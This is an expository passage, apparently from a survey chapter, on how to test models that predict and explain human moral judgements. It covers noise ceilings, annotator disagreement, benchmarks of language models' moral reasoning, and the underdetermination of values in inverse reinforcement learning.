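Random errors tend to cancel out when researchers ask more people, but a question's format can push many people's answers the same way. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in six studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with 719 participants in total. The studies compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated the two together. The reversal also appeared when the same people did both tasks. A likely explanation is that the number of people saved means little on its own but stands out beside another number.

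Participants favoured the direct killing more often in a matching task than when they chose between the acts or rated them. In matching tasks, people typically adjust one option until it seems as good as the other, which may draw their attention to the numbers.

Suppose a developer fits a model to people's ratings of single acts, then tests it on choices between pairs of acts. On this dilemma, a model that predicted the ratings perfectly would pick the act that most people reject in a direct comparison, so it would appear to have learned nothing. Testing it on more ratings would hide the problem. If people repeated their ratings perfectly, the ceiling would be 100%, and the model could reach it without the score showing that most people choose the other act when they compare the two directly.

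Researchers can address this by collecting held-out judgements in more than one format and reporting a score for each. If the verdicts reverse between formats, the prediction claim has to specify the format as well as the people. The explanation claim is harder to defend. Landy and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment, in response to the task. If so, there may be no underlying ranking of these two acts for a model to represent.

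### When people disagree

If people split 70 to 30 over an act, no single verdict can match more than 70% of them, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Over a test set, a model that gives the same verdict for everybody can score at most the average size of the majority. In Boerstler and colleagues' three controversial comparisons, the majorities were 63.2%, 52.9% and 71.9%, so such a model could match at most 63% of the answers. Models fitted to each participant could match up to about 87%, the average stability.

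The 52.9% figure is for the running dilemma. The average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so the figure does not mean that people were answering at random. Most of the variation came from participants who consistently disagreed with one another.

A ceiling calculated from a single answer per person cannot separate disagreement from error. Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023), in *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, estimated a ceiling for models that predict which emotion people see in a face. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Their seven models averaged 0.68 and the ceiling averaged 0.88. A model that predicts the same answer for every viewer could therefore improve on that average by up to 0.20, but could not gain the remaining 0.12. They attribute the 0.12 to individual differences, but they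 estimated it from how much labels varied across participants, so it may also include each participant's own inconsistency. To separate the two, researchers need several people to answer the same question several times each, as in the kidney studies.

### Predicting the majority, the distribution or the individual

The noise ceiling also depends on what the researcher wants the model to predict. The usual target is the majority label. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares ethical judgements by people and language models, uses the majority of three annotators and calls it a pragmatic comparison point, not moral ground truth. That caution is sensible, because three annotators are not even a reliable guide to what most people think. If a population splits 70 to 30, the majority of three randomly chosen people will hold the minority view 22% of the time. A model that always gave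 the population's majority verdict would match only 78% of such labels, or 84% with five annotators per case.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) uses a more elaborate method of combining labels, which assumes that each item has a true label and that annotators differ in how reliably they report it. The method estimates the labels and the annotators' reliability together, and generally gives less weight to annotators who often disagree with the others. This is reasonable when disagreement is error, as when people count cells in a photograph, but on a moral question it risks treating a consistent minority view as error.

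A second option is to predict the distribution of answers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when there is genuine uncertainty, the distribution is the correct target, not an approximation to one. A model scored against this target is exactly right if it outputs 70% for an act that divides people 70 to 30. If it outputs 100%, it is off by 30 points, even though it agrees with the majority.

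Russo, Röttger and colleagues tested language models this way in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025). They collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. To reduce the chance that the models would recall the original threads, they had a language model rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. They asked each model about each dilemma once for every human judgement on it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

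The best of the standard approaches combined answers from a panel of models, and its share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed but about 30 points when people were evenly split, because the models often still gave the same verdict. An average gap of 22 points is a weak result, because the dilemmas are spread almost evenly between 50–50 splits and full agreement, so always forecasting 50% "acceptable" would give a gap of about 25 points.

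To get more varied answers, Russo and colleagues recorded how often commenters on each topic mentioned values such as honesty or autonomy in their explanations. They sampled small sets of values in roughly these proportions and put a different set into each prompt. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on dilemmas with low consensus it fell from 31 to 5. The larger improvement on low-consensus dilemmas is weaker evidence, because always forecasting 50% would also be about 5 points off when the majority is between 50% and 60%. The average of 8 points is much harder to achieve without telling the dilemmas apart. The sampled values came from explanations across the whole dataset, including the test dilemmas, so the method was not tested on fully unseen data. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

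Distributions have a noise ceiling too. There were about 32 judgements per dilemma, and if a population is evenly split, the share in a random sample of 32 will be about 7 percentage points off on average. Even a model that predicted the population's split exactly would therefore usually differ from the split in the sample. These commenters were also not a random sample, since they chose which posts to answer and could read each other's comments.

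A model can correctly predict the distribution of views in a population without predicting which person holds which view. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tried to predict individual annotators' labels, using about 35,000 tweets in which 23 trained annotators had marked the moral values that each tweet expresses. *Beyond Human Judgment* uses the same collection but looks for one true label behind the disagreements. Ren and colleagues started with a language model that represents the text in the same way for every annotator, then added a layer that adjusts the prediction to each one.

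The models' scores are in macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100, is higher when a model finds more uses of each label with fewer false alarms, and counts rare labels as much as common ones. On tweets the models had not seen, the unadjusted model scored 62.6. Allowing for how readily each annotator uses each label raised this to 66.8, and giving each annotator a full set of weights raised it to 72.8. About two fifths of the improvement therefore came from the simplest adjustment, which may have little to do with anyone's values. An annotator who rarely marks a tweet as moral may have the same values as the others but a stricter idea of when to use the label.

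Ren and colleagues also tested against combined labels, after retraining the version without adjustments on such labels. The version with full weights did clearly worse than the retrained one. To produce a combined label, the version with full weights had to average its predictions for all 23 annotators, including many who had never labelled similar tweets. A developer who looked only at combined labels would have rejected the model that best predicted the annotators' individual labels.

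Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts*, compared several of these levels in one experiment. They had 1,079 people rate how strongly 19 values appeared in posts. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put the values in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| What they compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
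|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| A model that also used the person's answers to 25 calibration questions | 0.334 |

The numbers are low partly because the measure gives low scores on posts where most values are rated zero, and Epstein and colleagues advise comparing them only with each other. Both trained models agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, so agreement between two people is not a ceiling on how well a model can do, for the same reason that a person's agreement with herself is not. When annotators disagree this much, being "as good as a human annotator" is a lower standard than it sounds.

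These two studies of individuals are about noticing values in a text, not judging whether an act is right or wrong. The kidney follow-up did ask for moral verdicts, and there the neural networks fitted to each person made fewer errors than the language model trained on pooled answers, for both stable and unstable participants. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of model also differ in design. All three studies tested their models on new cases from people whose other answers were in the training data, so the scores may not hold for new people.

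## Testing whether the model reaches verdicts for human reasons

In a standard test of self-control, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets whichever tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A model fitted to their choices would correctly predict that they end up with two treats, but would represent them as preferring fewer treats. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) uses this example to argue that a person's choices do not define what she values.

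If a model represents the reasons behind people's verdicts, as the explanation claim says, its verdicts should change when theirs do as someone alters a case, even in ways that never occurred in the training data. To test this, researchers need cases where different reasons would lead to different verdicts, whereas more cases like those people have already judged are enough to test the model's predictions.

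### What an account of values should do

Sotala, in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, a blog post from 2015, had already listed eight criteria for a model of one person's values. The most general is that it should help engineers build AI systems that serve human interests. The other seven say that the model should

- be psychologically realistic, so that it does not predict behaviour that people are known not to show
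- be specific enough to test
- be functional, meaning that it says how values drive behaviour
- fit existing theories in psychology and related fields
- represent internal conflict, as when an addict wants a drug and also wants not to want it
- represent values that change
- extend existing values to new situations

Sotala illustrates the last criterion with American property law, which used to give landowners control of everything above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress and the Supreme Court decided that pilots flying over private land were not trespassing. A model fitted to earlier judgements about trespass would probably have given the opposite answer. To get this right, it would have needed to represent why people wanted control over their land, since a plane passing far overhead hardly interferes with what they wanted it for.

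The kidney model from the running example meets some of these criteria. It is easy to test, but its fixed weights cannot represent a respondent who is torn between two principles or changing her mind. It gives an answer about any new patient, but only by adding up the same features.

In 2016, Sotala proposed defining values as concepts that group together situations in which a person has previously received rewards. The person then comes to value those situations for their own sake, and the brain may store this partly as good or bad feelings attached to the concept. Sotala concedes that the definition is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so it fails his own criterion of testability. He also says it would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements. A definition broad enough to cover everything people value is hard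 to refute. More recent studies have tested narrower consequences of the explanation claim, mostly on language models, which can generate reasons as well as verdicts.

### Comparing stated reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares the reasons that people and models give when they judge the same cases. The researchers selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five sections, and had people and seven language models label them. In three sections, the annotators also picked reasons from a fixed list. Anyone who judged an everyday act wrong, for example, chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect.

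Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority's verdict on 88–89% of items. The researchers compared sets of principles using Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both parties chose divided by the number at least one chose. If a person picks harm and truthfulness and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. Where annotators could pick only one reason, the score is how often two of them picked the same one.

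| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind calling an everyday act wrong | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles behind judging an excuse | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Main reason for accepting or rejecting an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reason for judging an expectation fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The gap between 0.42 and 0.35 is small. The overlap between people and models is more than four fifths of the overlap between people, who often gave different reasons from one another. The study reports no margin of error for these figures, and its annotators were five people of broadly Central European background, so one unusual annotator could shift the results considerably. The 0.35 also pools all seven models, including one that matched the majority on only 78.5% of items, and the figure for the three leading models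 could be higher. Jaccard overlap also falls when one party lists extra principles. If a person picks harm and a model picks harm and respect, they score 0.5 even though the model included the person's only principle.

The kinds of reasons people and models chose are more informative than the average overlap. In the section on excuses, someone mentions a duty and someone else gives a reason for not doing it. In one item, the question is "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators did so mainly because it was irrelevant to the duty, while all the models chose "morally wrong". Across the section, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models also chose promise-keeping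 much less often than people did.

A consistent difference like this is unlikely to be noise, but it may come from how people and models used the labels. The excuse about the stolen car is both irrelevant to the toll and an admission of wrongdoing, but annotators could choose only one main reason. Five people with similar backgrounds could easily share a convention for choosing between the two that the models lacked.

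The researchers say that the models' stated reasons are not evidence of what caused their verdicts. The same doubt applies to people. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who described a brother and sister who sleep together once, secretly, using two kinds of contraception. Most people immediately say that this is wrong. Asked why, they may mention birth defects, which the story has nearly ruled out. Haidt concludes that people usually construct moral reasoning after reaching a judgement. If he is right, a model that gives the same reasons as people may have learned only how they defend their verdicts. By the same argument, a model that gives different reasons could still be responding to the same features of a case as people do.

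Changing the feature that someone cites would provide better evidence. If models reject excuses for mentioning wrongdoing, they should also reject good excuses that mention it. "I can't drive you to the airport because I lost my licence for drunk driving" admits to a wrong but is clearly relevant. People who care about relevance would accept it, so if models rejected it, the different reasons would have led to different verdicts.

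### Separating features that occur together

The *Deep Value Benchmark* tests whether a language model predicts a user's choices from her values or from superficial features that accompany them. Each prompt shows the model a series of choices that a fictional user made between AI products. The user always prefers the option that combines a certain value with a certain superficial feature. For example, she might choose assistants that avoid harm and write formally over assistants that are fair and write informally. The model must then predict her choice when the pairing is reversed, so that one assistant avoids harm but writes informally and the other is fair but writes formally.

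Nine models followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 trials. Guessing would give 50%, and every model scored below that. Putting forty examples in the prompt instead of five made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features.

However, a rate of 30% does not mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. The value and the superficial feature predict the user's earlier choices equally well, and because she is fictional, there is no fact about which one she cared about. The researchers acknowledge that predicting the choice that fits the value is not always reasonable. When they checked their materials with human participants, the participants could say which option expressed which value 98% of the time. But these participants had been told the values and did not have to work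 them out from examples, so the check does not show that people would have done better than the models at the same task.

More worryingly, the rate rose only to 33% when prompts explicitly told the models to go by the deeper value, which removed the ambiguity about what to predict. When the researchers instead told the models which values the options expressed, the models matched options to values accurately. This suggests they had trouble inferring the value from the examples. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

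The same design would work for a model fitted to real people. Suppose every patient in a kidney survey either had one dependant and did not drink, or had no dependants and drank. A model that gave all the weight to dependants and a model that gave it all to drinking would get identical scores on held-out choices from that survey. To tell them apart, a researcher would add a pair in which a drinker with dependants competes with a non-drinker who has none. Real respondents can also judge this new pair, so the researcher could check each model's prediction against their choices.

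### Finding the facts that matter

In all these tests, someone has chosen in advance which facts the model receives. The kidney model, for example, receives a short list of attributes that survey respondents had picked out as relevant. It never has to identify morally relevant facts itself, which is part of what people do when they judge a real situation.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Six models and some members of the public did these five tasks. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each task. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

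The scenarios in the first experiment came from published datasets and made the moral issues obvious. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any task. The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios with the morally loaded language removed and, according to the 2025 preprint by Kilov and colleagues, morally irrelevant information deliberately included. Here no model beat the public at identifying relevant features, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped the most. Its scores imply that raters would have preferred its answers to the public's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

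Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because what matters in each scenario has already been picked out for the model. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways too. The second had new scenarios that the models could not have seen in training, a new group of human respondents, and raters who lived mostly in Britain rather than North America. The scores are also relative to the human answers, so part of the drop could reflect better human answers in the second experiment. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each scenario, so the models were not compared with typical answers.

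It is also unclear whether the raters could recognise moral skill. In the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues included answers from professional moral philosophers, which did no better than the public's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better than anyone else at judging everyday situations, or the raters may have rewarded clear or familiar writing. The researchers accept that differences in style between people and models may have influenced the ratings. A more direct test would add a fact that people consider irrelevant and check whether the model's verdict stays the same.

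### Checking for a consistent ranking

If a model reaches verdicts by weighing one value against another, its choices should usually fit some ranking of those values. They should also be *transitive*: if the model treats a betrayal as worse than an insult, and an insult as worse than a broken rule, it should treat the betrayal as worse than the broken rule. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five language models for this in *Do large language models rank moral values?*

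The researchers used short descriptions of acts that each violate one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the model had to say which of two acts was morally worse. The researchers used six sets of acts of different severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

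Since these are probabilities, a model can be consistent in more than one sense.

| Requirement | Sets of choices that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed with a probability of at least 50% on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed with a probability of at least 90% on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

The last requirement allows for a model that represents several moral outlooks at once. P(x, y) is the probability that the model chooses x as worse than y. If P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both 1, every ranking in the mixture must rate x worse than y and y worse than z, so P(x, z) must also be 1. If P(x, z) is 0.5 instead, the model still loosely fits a single ranking, but no mixture could produce its choices. Conversely, if P(x, y) = P(y, z) = 0.6 and P(x, z) = 0.4, a mixture of rankings fits but no single ranking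 does, because the model more often than not chooses x as worse than y, y as worse than z, and z as worse than x.

Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as partial and unstable, but 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. There are 5,040 ways to rank seven principles and about 2.1 million patterns of choices over 21 pairs. If a model had favoured one side of each pair at random, only about one set in 400 would have fitted a ranking.

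The effect of presentation order undermines the idea that the rankings express values. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and each level of severity. In 26 of 30 cases, switching the order changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to fit one. In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of all in one order and second least bad in the other. A habit of picking whichever act comes first can even create a consistent ranking. If a researcher always presents acts in the order of a fixed list, a model with this habit will appear to rank them in that order, and reversing the presentation will reverse the ranking. The researchers therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing values.

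They also found that averaging hid the problem. When they averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like most people in earlier research. But for three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Reporting only averages would have made these models appear to have a stable, human-like order of values that they did not apply in any one set.

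The kidney model would pass this test whatever its weights were, because it gives each patient a number and numbers always form a ranking. Passing is therefore no evidence that its weights are right. Human judgements also depend on how a question is presented, as the reversals found by Landy and colleagues show. If some people have no stable ranking, a model that explains their judgements should not have one either. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that people's moral choices are transitive, but they did not test people themselves. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have made the models' choices more or less consistent.

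### Scientific regret minimization

Simple models, such as one that adds up weighted features, are easy to understand but may leave out considerations that matter to people. Researchers can look for these in the cases where the model's predictions are furthest from the data, but in a large dataset the largest errors are often noise. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) propose comparing the simple model's predictions with those of a flexible machine-learning model instead of with the data. The name refers to the idea that a scientist should regret only errors that she could have avoided.

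Suppose 70% of people would spare the group on the left in some dilemma, and the simple model predicts 60%. Only ten people have faced this dilemma, and five of them spared the left. Compared with these data, the simple model's prediction looks 10 points too high, but it is actually 10 points too low. A neural network that has learned from many similar dilemmas might predict 68%. Compared with the network's prediction, the simple model's is 8 points too low, which is close to its true error of 10 points.

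More generally, let f be the true value, y the recorded one, g the simple model's prediction and n the network's. Then on average

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + noise variance

(n − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²

The term (f − g)² is the simple model's real error, which the scientist wants to know. The network is a better guide to this error than the data are when the last two terms in the second line add up to less than the noise variance. This happens once there is enough data to make the network accurate. Nobody can observe f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough data when the network predicted people's choices better than the simple model did.

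They tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model gave each kind of character a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted penalties if sparing that side required the car to swerve or if the pedestrians were crossing illegally. It had 22 adjustable numbers, and the network had more than 3,000. The simple model did better on small samples, but the network overtook it on large ones, so the simple model had missed patterns in people's judgements.

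The simple model's largest error came from a dilemma between saving four people and saving a dog and three cats. More than 99% of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill the people. The simple model strongly predicted the opposite, and the network's prediction was roughly the same. A scientist who trusted the data here might have added a special principle about cats. Agrawal and colleagues treat the result as noise, but ordinary random variation would not make nearly all of 649 people give an unusual answer. A recording error or a group of joking participants seems more likely. The network is useful here too, because it shows that the answers do not fit those to similar dilemmas.

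The researchers looked at where the simple model and the network disagreed, and found that people also respond to how the two groups differ, for instance in age or sex. Adding principles of this kind closed much of the gap. The researchers also identified three more specific patterns, which they call criminal dehumanization, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility, and confirmed them in new preregistered experiments. These experiments are better evidence for the explanation claim than the improved fit is, because they tested the proposed reasons on new cases.

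The method has limits as a test of explanation. It needs a lot of data, and a network fitted to one respondent's few hundred kidney choices may be no more accurate than a weighted sum. The network is also given only the features in the dataset, so it cannot reveal a consideration that nobody recorded. If the simple model eventually predicts as well as the network, it has captured the patterns the network could find, but other simple models with different values might capture them equally well.

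### Performance and competence

Wasson and colleagues take their main distinction from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues. It separates moral *performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, which is producing them in response to the relevant moral considerations. A model that rejects the stolen-car excuse performs well, but it is not competent if it does so only because the word "stole" appears.

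The explanation claim is easy to confuse with a claim of competence. Kilov and colleagues compare morality with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. A student who believes this might say that 8 divided by 0.5 is 4. A model that represents her false belief explains her answer but isn't competent at arithmetic, since a competent system would answer 16 and fail to predict hers. Similarly, a model could correctly explain a population's moral judgements by representing that population's prejudices, and it would then respond to morally irrelevant considerations.

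Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related distinction between two tasks for language models. One is to predict how a population's judgements on a question will be distributed. The other is to give a judgement and validly derive it from the principles of a moral theory. A model can do either without the other, for instance by correctly applying a theory that the population rejects. Neither task is the same as explaining people's verdicts, because most people do not derive them from a theory.

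Reliable prediction is enough for some purposes. A hospital that wants to know whether the public will accept a new rule for its waiting list needs an accurate forecast, and it doesn't matter how the model produces it. The same is true when the hospital uses a model to flag cases on which people are likely to disagree, so that a committee can discuss them. In both examples the model predicts people's reactions, the hospital can check the predictions against new answers, and a person still makes the decision.

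The reply is weaker when the model makes the decision or when circumstances change. A patient who does not get a kidney can reasonably ask why, and a model that only predicts public opinion cannot show whether the public had a good reason. Changed circumstances are a problem even for pure forecasting. Suppose a new treatment made waiting for a kidney painless. Among the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, those who gave priority to long waits because patients suffer on dialysis would probably change their answers, while those who did so out of fairness would not. A model with a single weight on waiting time does not distinguish these reasons, so the hospital would learn of the change only when the predictions started to fail.

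## Why the same judgements fit different values

Suppose that everyone who compared patients A and B saw A listed first, and 60% chose A. In the running example, a gap of 0.4 between the values that people assign to the two patients explains this result. But people also tend to pick whichever option comes first. If this order effect adds 0.4 to the first patient's score, respondents could value A and B equally and still choose A 60% of the time. A value gap of 0.2 with an order effect of 0.2 fits just as well, and so does a gap of 0.1 in B's favour with an order effect of 0.5. The data determine only the sum of the value gap and the order effect, and more answers in the same format would not separate the two. This problem is called *underdetermination*, which means that the same data fit several incompatible accounts of what people value.

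The researcher can fix this simply by randomising the order, so that half the respondents see B first. If people's values explain the result, A gets about 60% in either position, whereas if the order explains it, A gets 60% when listed first and 40% when listed second. Randomising also lets the researcher separate the two effects when both are present. If A gets 65% when first and 55% when second, the score differences are about 0.62 and 0.20. Their average, 0.41, is the gap in value, and half the distance between them, 0.21, is the order effect.

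However, the experiment shows only that position affects people's choices. The researcher calls this effect a bias because nobody thinks that being at the top of a page is a reason to get a kidney. That is surely right, but the choices don't show it. In other cases, calling an effect a bias is controversial. Respondents who pass over heavy drinkers may be acting on the value that patients should take responsibility for their health, or on a prejudice that they would disown. Randomising can show how much drinking affects their choices, but not which of these descriptions is correct.

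### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this difficulty is general. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what an agent wants from what it does. Making a moral judgement is also something a person does, so the result applies to moral judgements too.

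They describe a person with two functions. The *reward function*, R, represents what she values. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her reasoning, habits and biases. Her behaviour is p(R), the result of applying the planner to the reward function. An observer sees the behaviour and wants to know R, but many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. Three of them fit the kidney data:

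| Weight per life-year | Weight per dependant | How the respondent chooses | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Tends to pick the patient she values more | 60% |
| −0.1 | −0.6 | Tends to pick the patient she values less | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit for each pair, whatever she values | 60% |

The respondent in the second row wants patients to die early and leave dependants behind, but she plans so badly that she makes exactly the same choices as the respondent in the first. If −p is a planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. The third respondent values nothing, and her planner contains a complete list of her choices. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

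Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so observing more of her behaviour cannot help. Their problem is worse than the more familiar one described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of methods from economics and machine learning. Even if people plan well, as economists usually assume, several reward functions fit the same sequence of choices. For example, a model that rewards each action by the logarithm of how often people take it fits their behaviour perfectly but can mispredict what they will do when circumstances change. Experiments can help with this more familiar problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant, but the proof assumes that the observer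 knows how she plans.

All three rows of the table support the prediction claim equally, since they give the same probabilities. They differ when someone uses the inferred values to improve on people's choices. Suppose a hospital wants to remove the noise and always pick the patient whom respondents value more. It would pick A under the values in the first row and B under those in the second, but under those in the third, neither patient is valued more. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does on the basis of behaviour alone, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function compatible with everything it has observed.

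### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

The second and third rows look contrived, and scientists usually set aside contrived hypotheses in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has four steps:

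1. Take any pair that fits a person's behaviour, including the true one. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour.
2. Another short addition turns the program for the behaviour into a program for the third kind of pair, with a planner that ignores its input and a reward of zero for everything.
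3. The third kind of pair is therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
4. Any pair can be reversed by adding two minus signs, so the true pair and its reverse are about equally simple.

There is also a simple pair of planner and reward function under which the person makes no mistakes. The reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. If a respondent misreads the survey and clicks on the wrong patient, this pair implies that she wanted to choose that patient.

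The argument so far shows only that simplicity cannot single out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are errors and how large those errors are. If so, simplicity would count against the true pair. For instance, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational, which suggests that behaviour alone does not determine the answer. This part of the argument is less secure, because disagreement about errors shows that nobody has found a short rule for identifying them, but one might still exist. The conclusion holds without the conjecture, since simplicity already cannot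 distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the program "0" and every other pair needs a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take only a short program. This is a mild requirement, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. According to their appendix, simplicity still does not identify the true pair if slow programs are penalised. Penalising only complex planners or only complex reward functions does not solve the problem either, since no reward function is simpler than one that is always zero.

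Researchers do use simplicity to choose between real theories of this kind, but it does not always favour theories in which people have stable values. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains behaviour by the social norms and scripts people have learned, and holds that people construct their preferences on the spot from memories, context and identity. It claims that this theory explains the same data as theories of utility maximisation with fewer basic assumptions, and concludes that Occam's razor favours it. The theory is much more plausible than the one in the third row of the table, because learned scripts respond to the situation. But if it is right, a kidney model's weights summarise what people say without representing anything they consistently value.

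### Assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what a respondent values is a fact about her psychology. The explanation claim requires an assumption about which of her choices are mistakes by her own standards, and the moral claim also requires one about whether her values are correct.

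Researchers usually assume that people choose nearly rationally, with some random error. The Bradley–Terry model builds in this assumption by treating people as more likely to choose the option they value more. This rules out the second and third rows of the table before anyone collects data.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the inferred rewards can depend on the assumption. The researchers simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around a grid where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, and others had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. A neural network then learned the agents' planner and rewards together. In one version, the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. Someone who planned well using the rewards it inferred would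 have collected 86.4% of the maximum reward on average. Without this first step, the figure was 2.6%.

But the version without the first step predicted behaviour better. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfectly rational agent's moves, against 63.6% for the version with better rewards. A researcher who chose between them by held-out accuracy would have picked the one whose inferred values were almost worthless. The task was simple and the agents were artificial, but this meant that Shah and colleagues knew the true rewards and could detect the failure. With human respondents, they would have had only the prediction scores.

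People are not perfectly rational, so it also matters how accurate the assumption has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of human behaviour lead to only small errors in the inferred rewards. This is reassuring if a researcher's model is already roughly right, but behaviour alone cannot show whether it is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how preferences relate to behaviour. They work out how far people can depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong.

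Even a correct model of a person's bias may not be enough to identify their values. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but some of them would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. This pattern fits a person who discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the behaviour of agents that discount this way does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

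Another approach starts with tasks where the researcher already knows what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses such tasks to learn how people's behaviour relates to their rewards. A kidney survey could include two patients who are identical except that one would gain 20 years of life and the other would gain two. If a respondent values life and reliably picks the first patient, she is not choosing like the respondent in the second row. Her choice is evidence, but the claim that she values life is a normative assumption, though about as safe as such assumptions get. The researcher must also assume that she chooses the same way in hard cases, which is less safe.

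### Evidence from psychology and neuroscience

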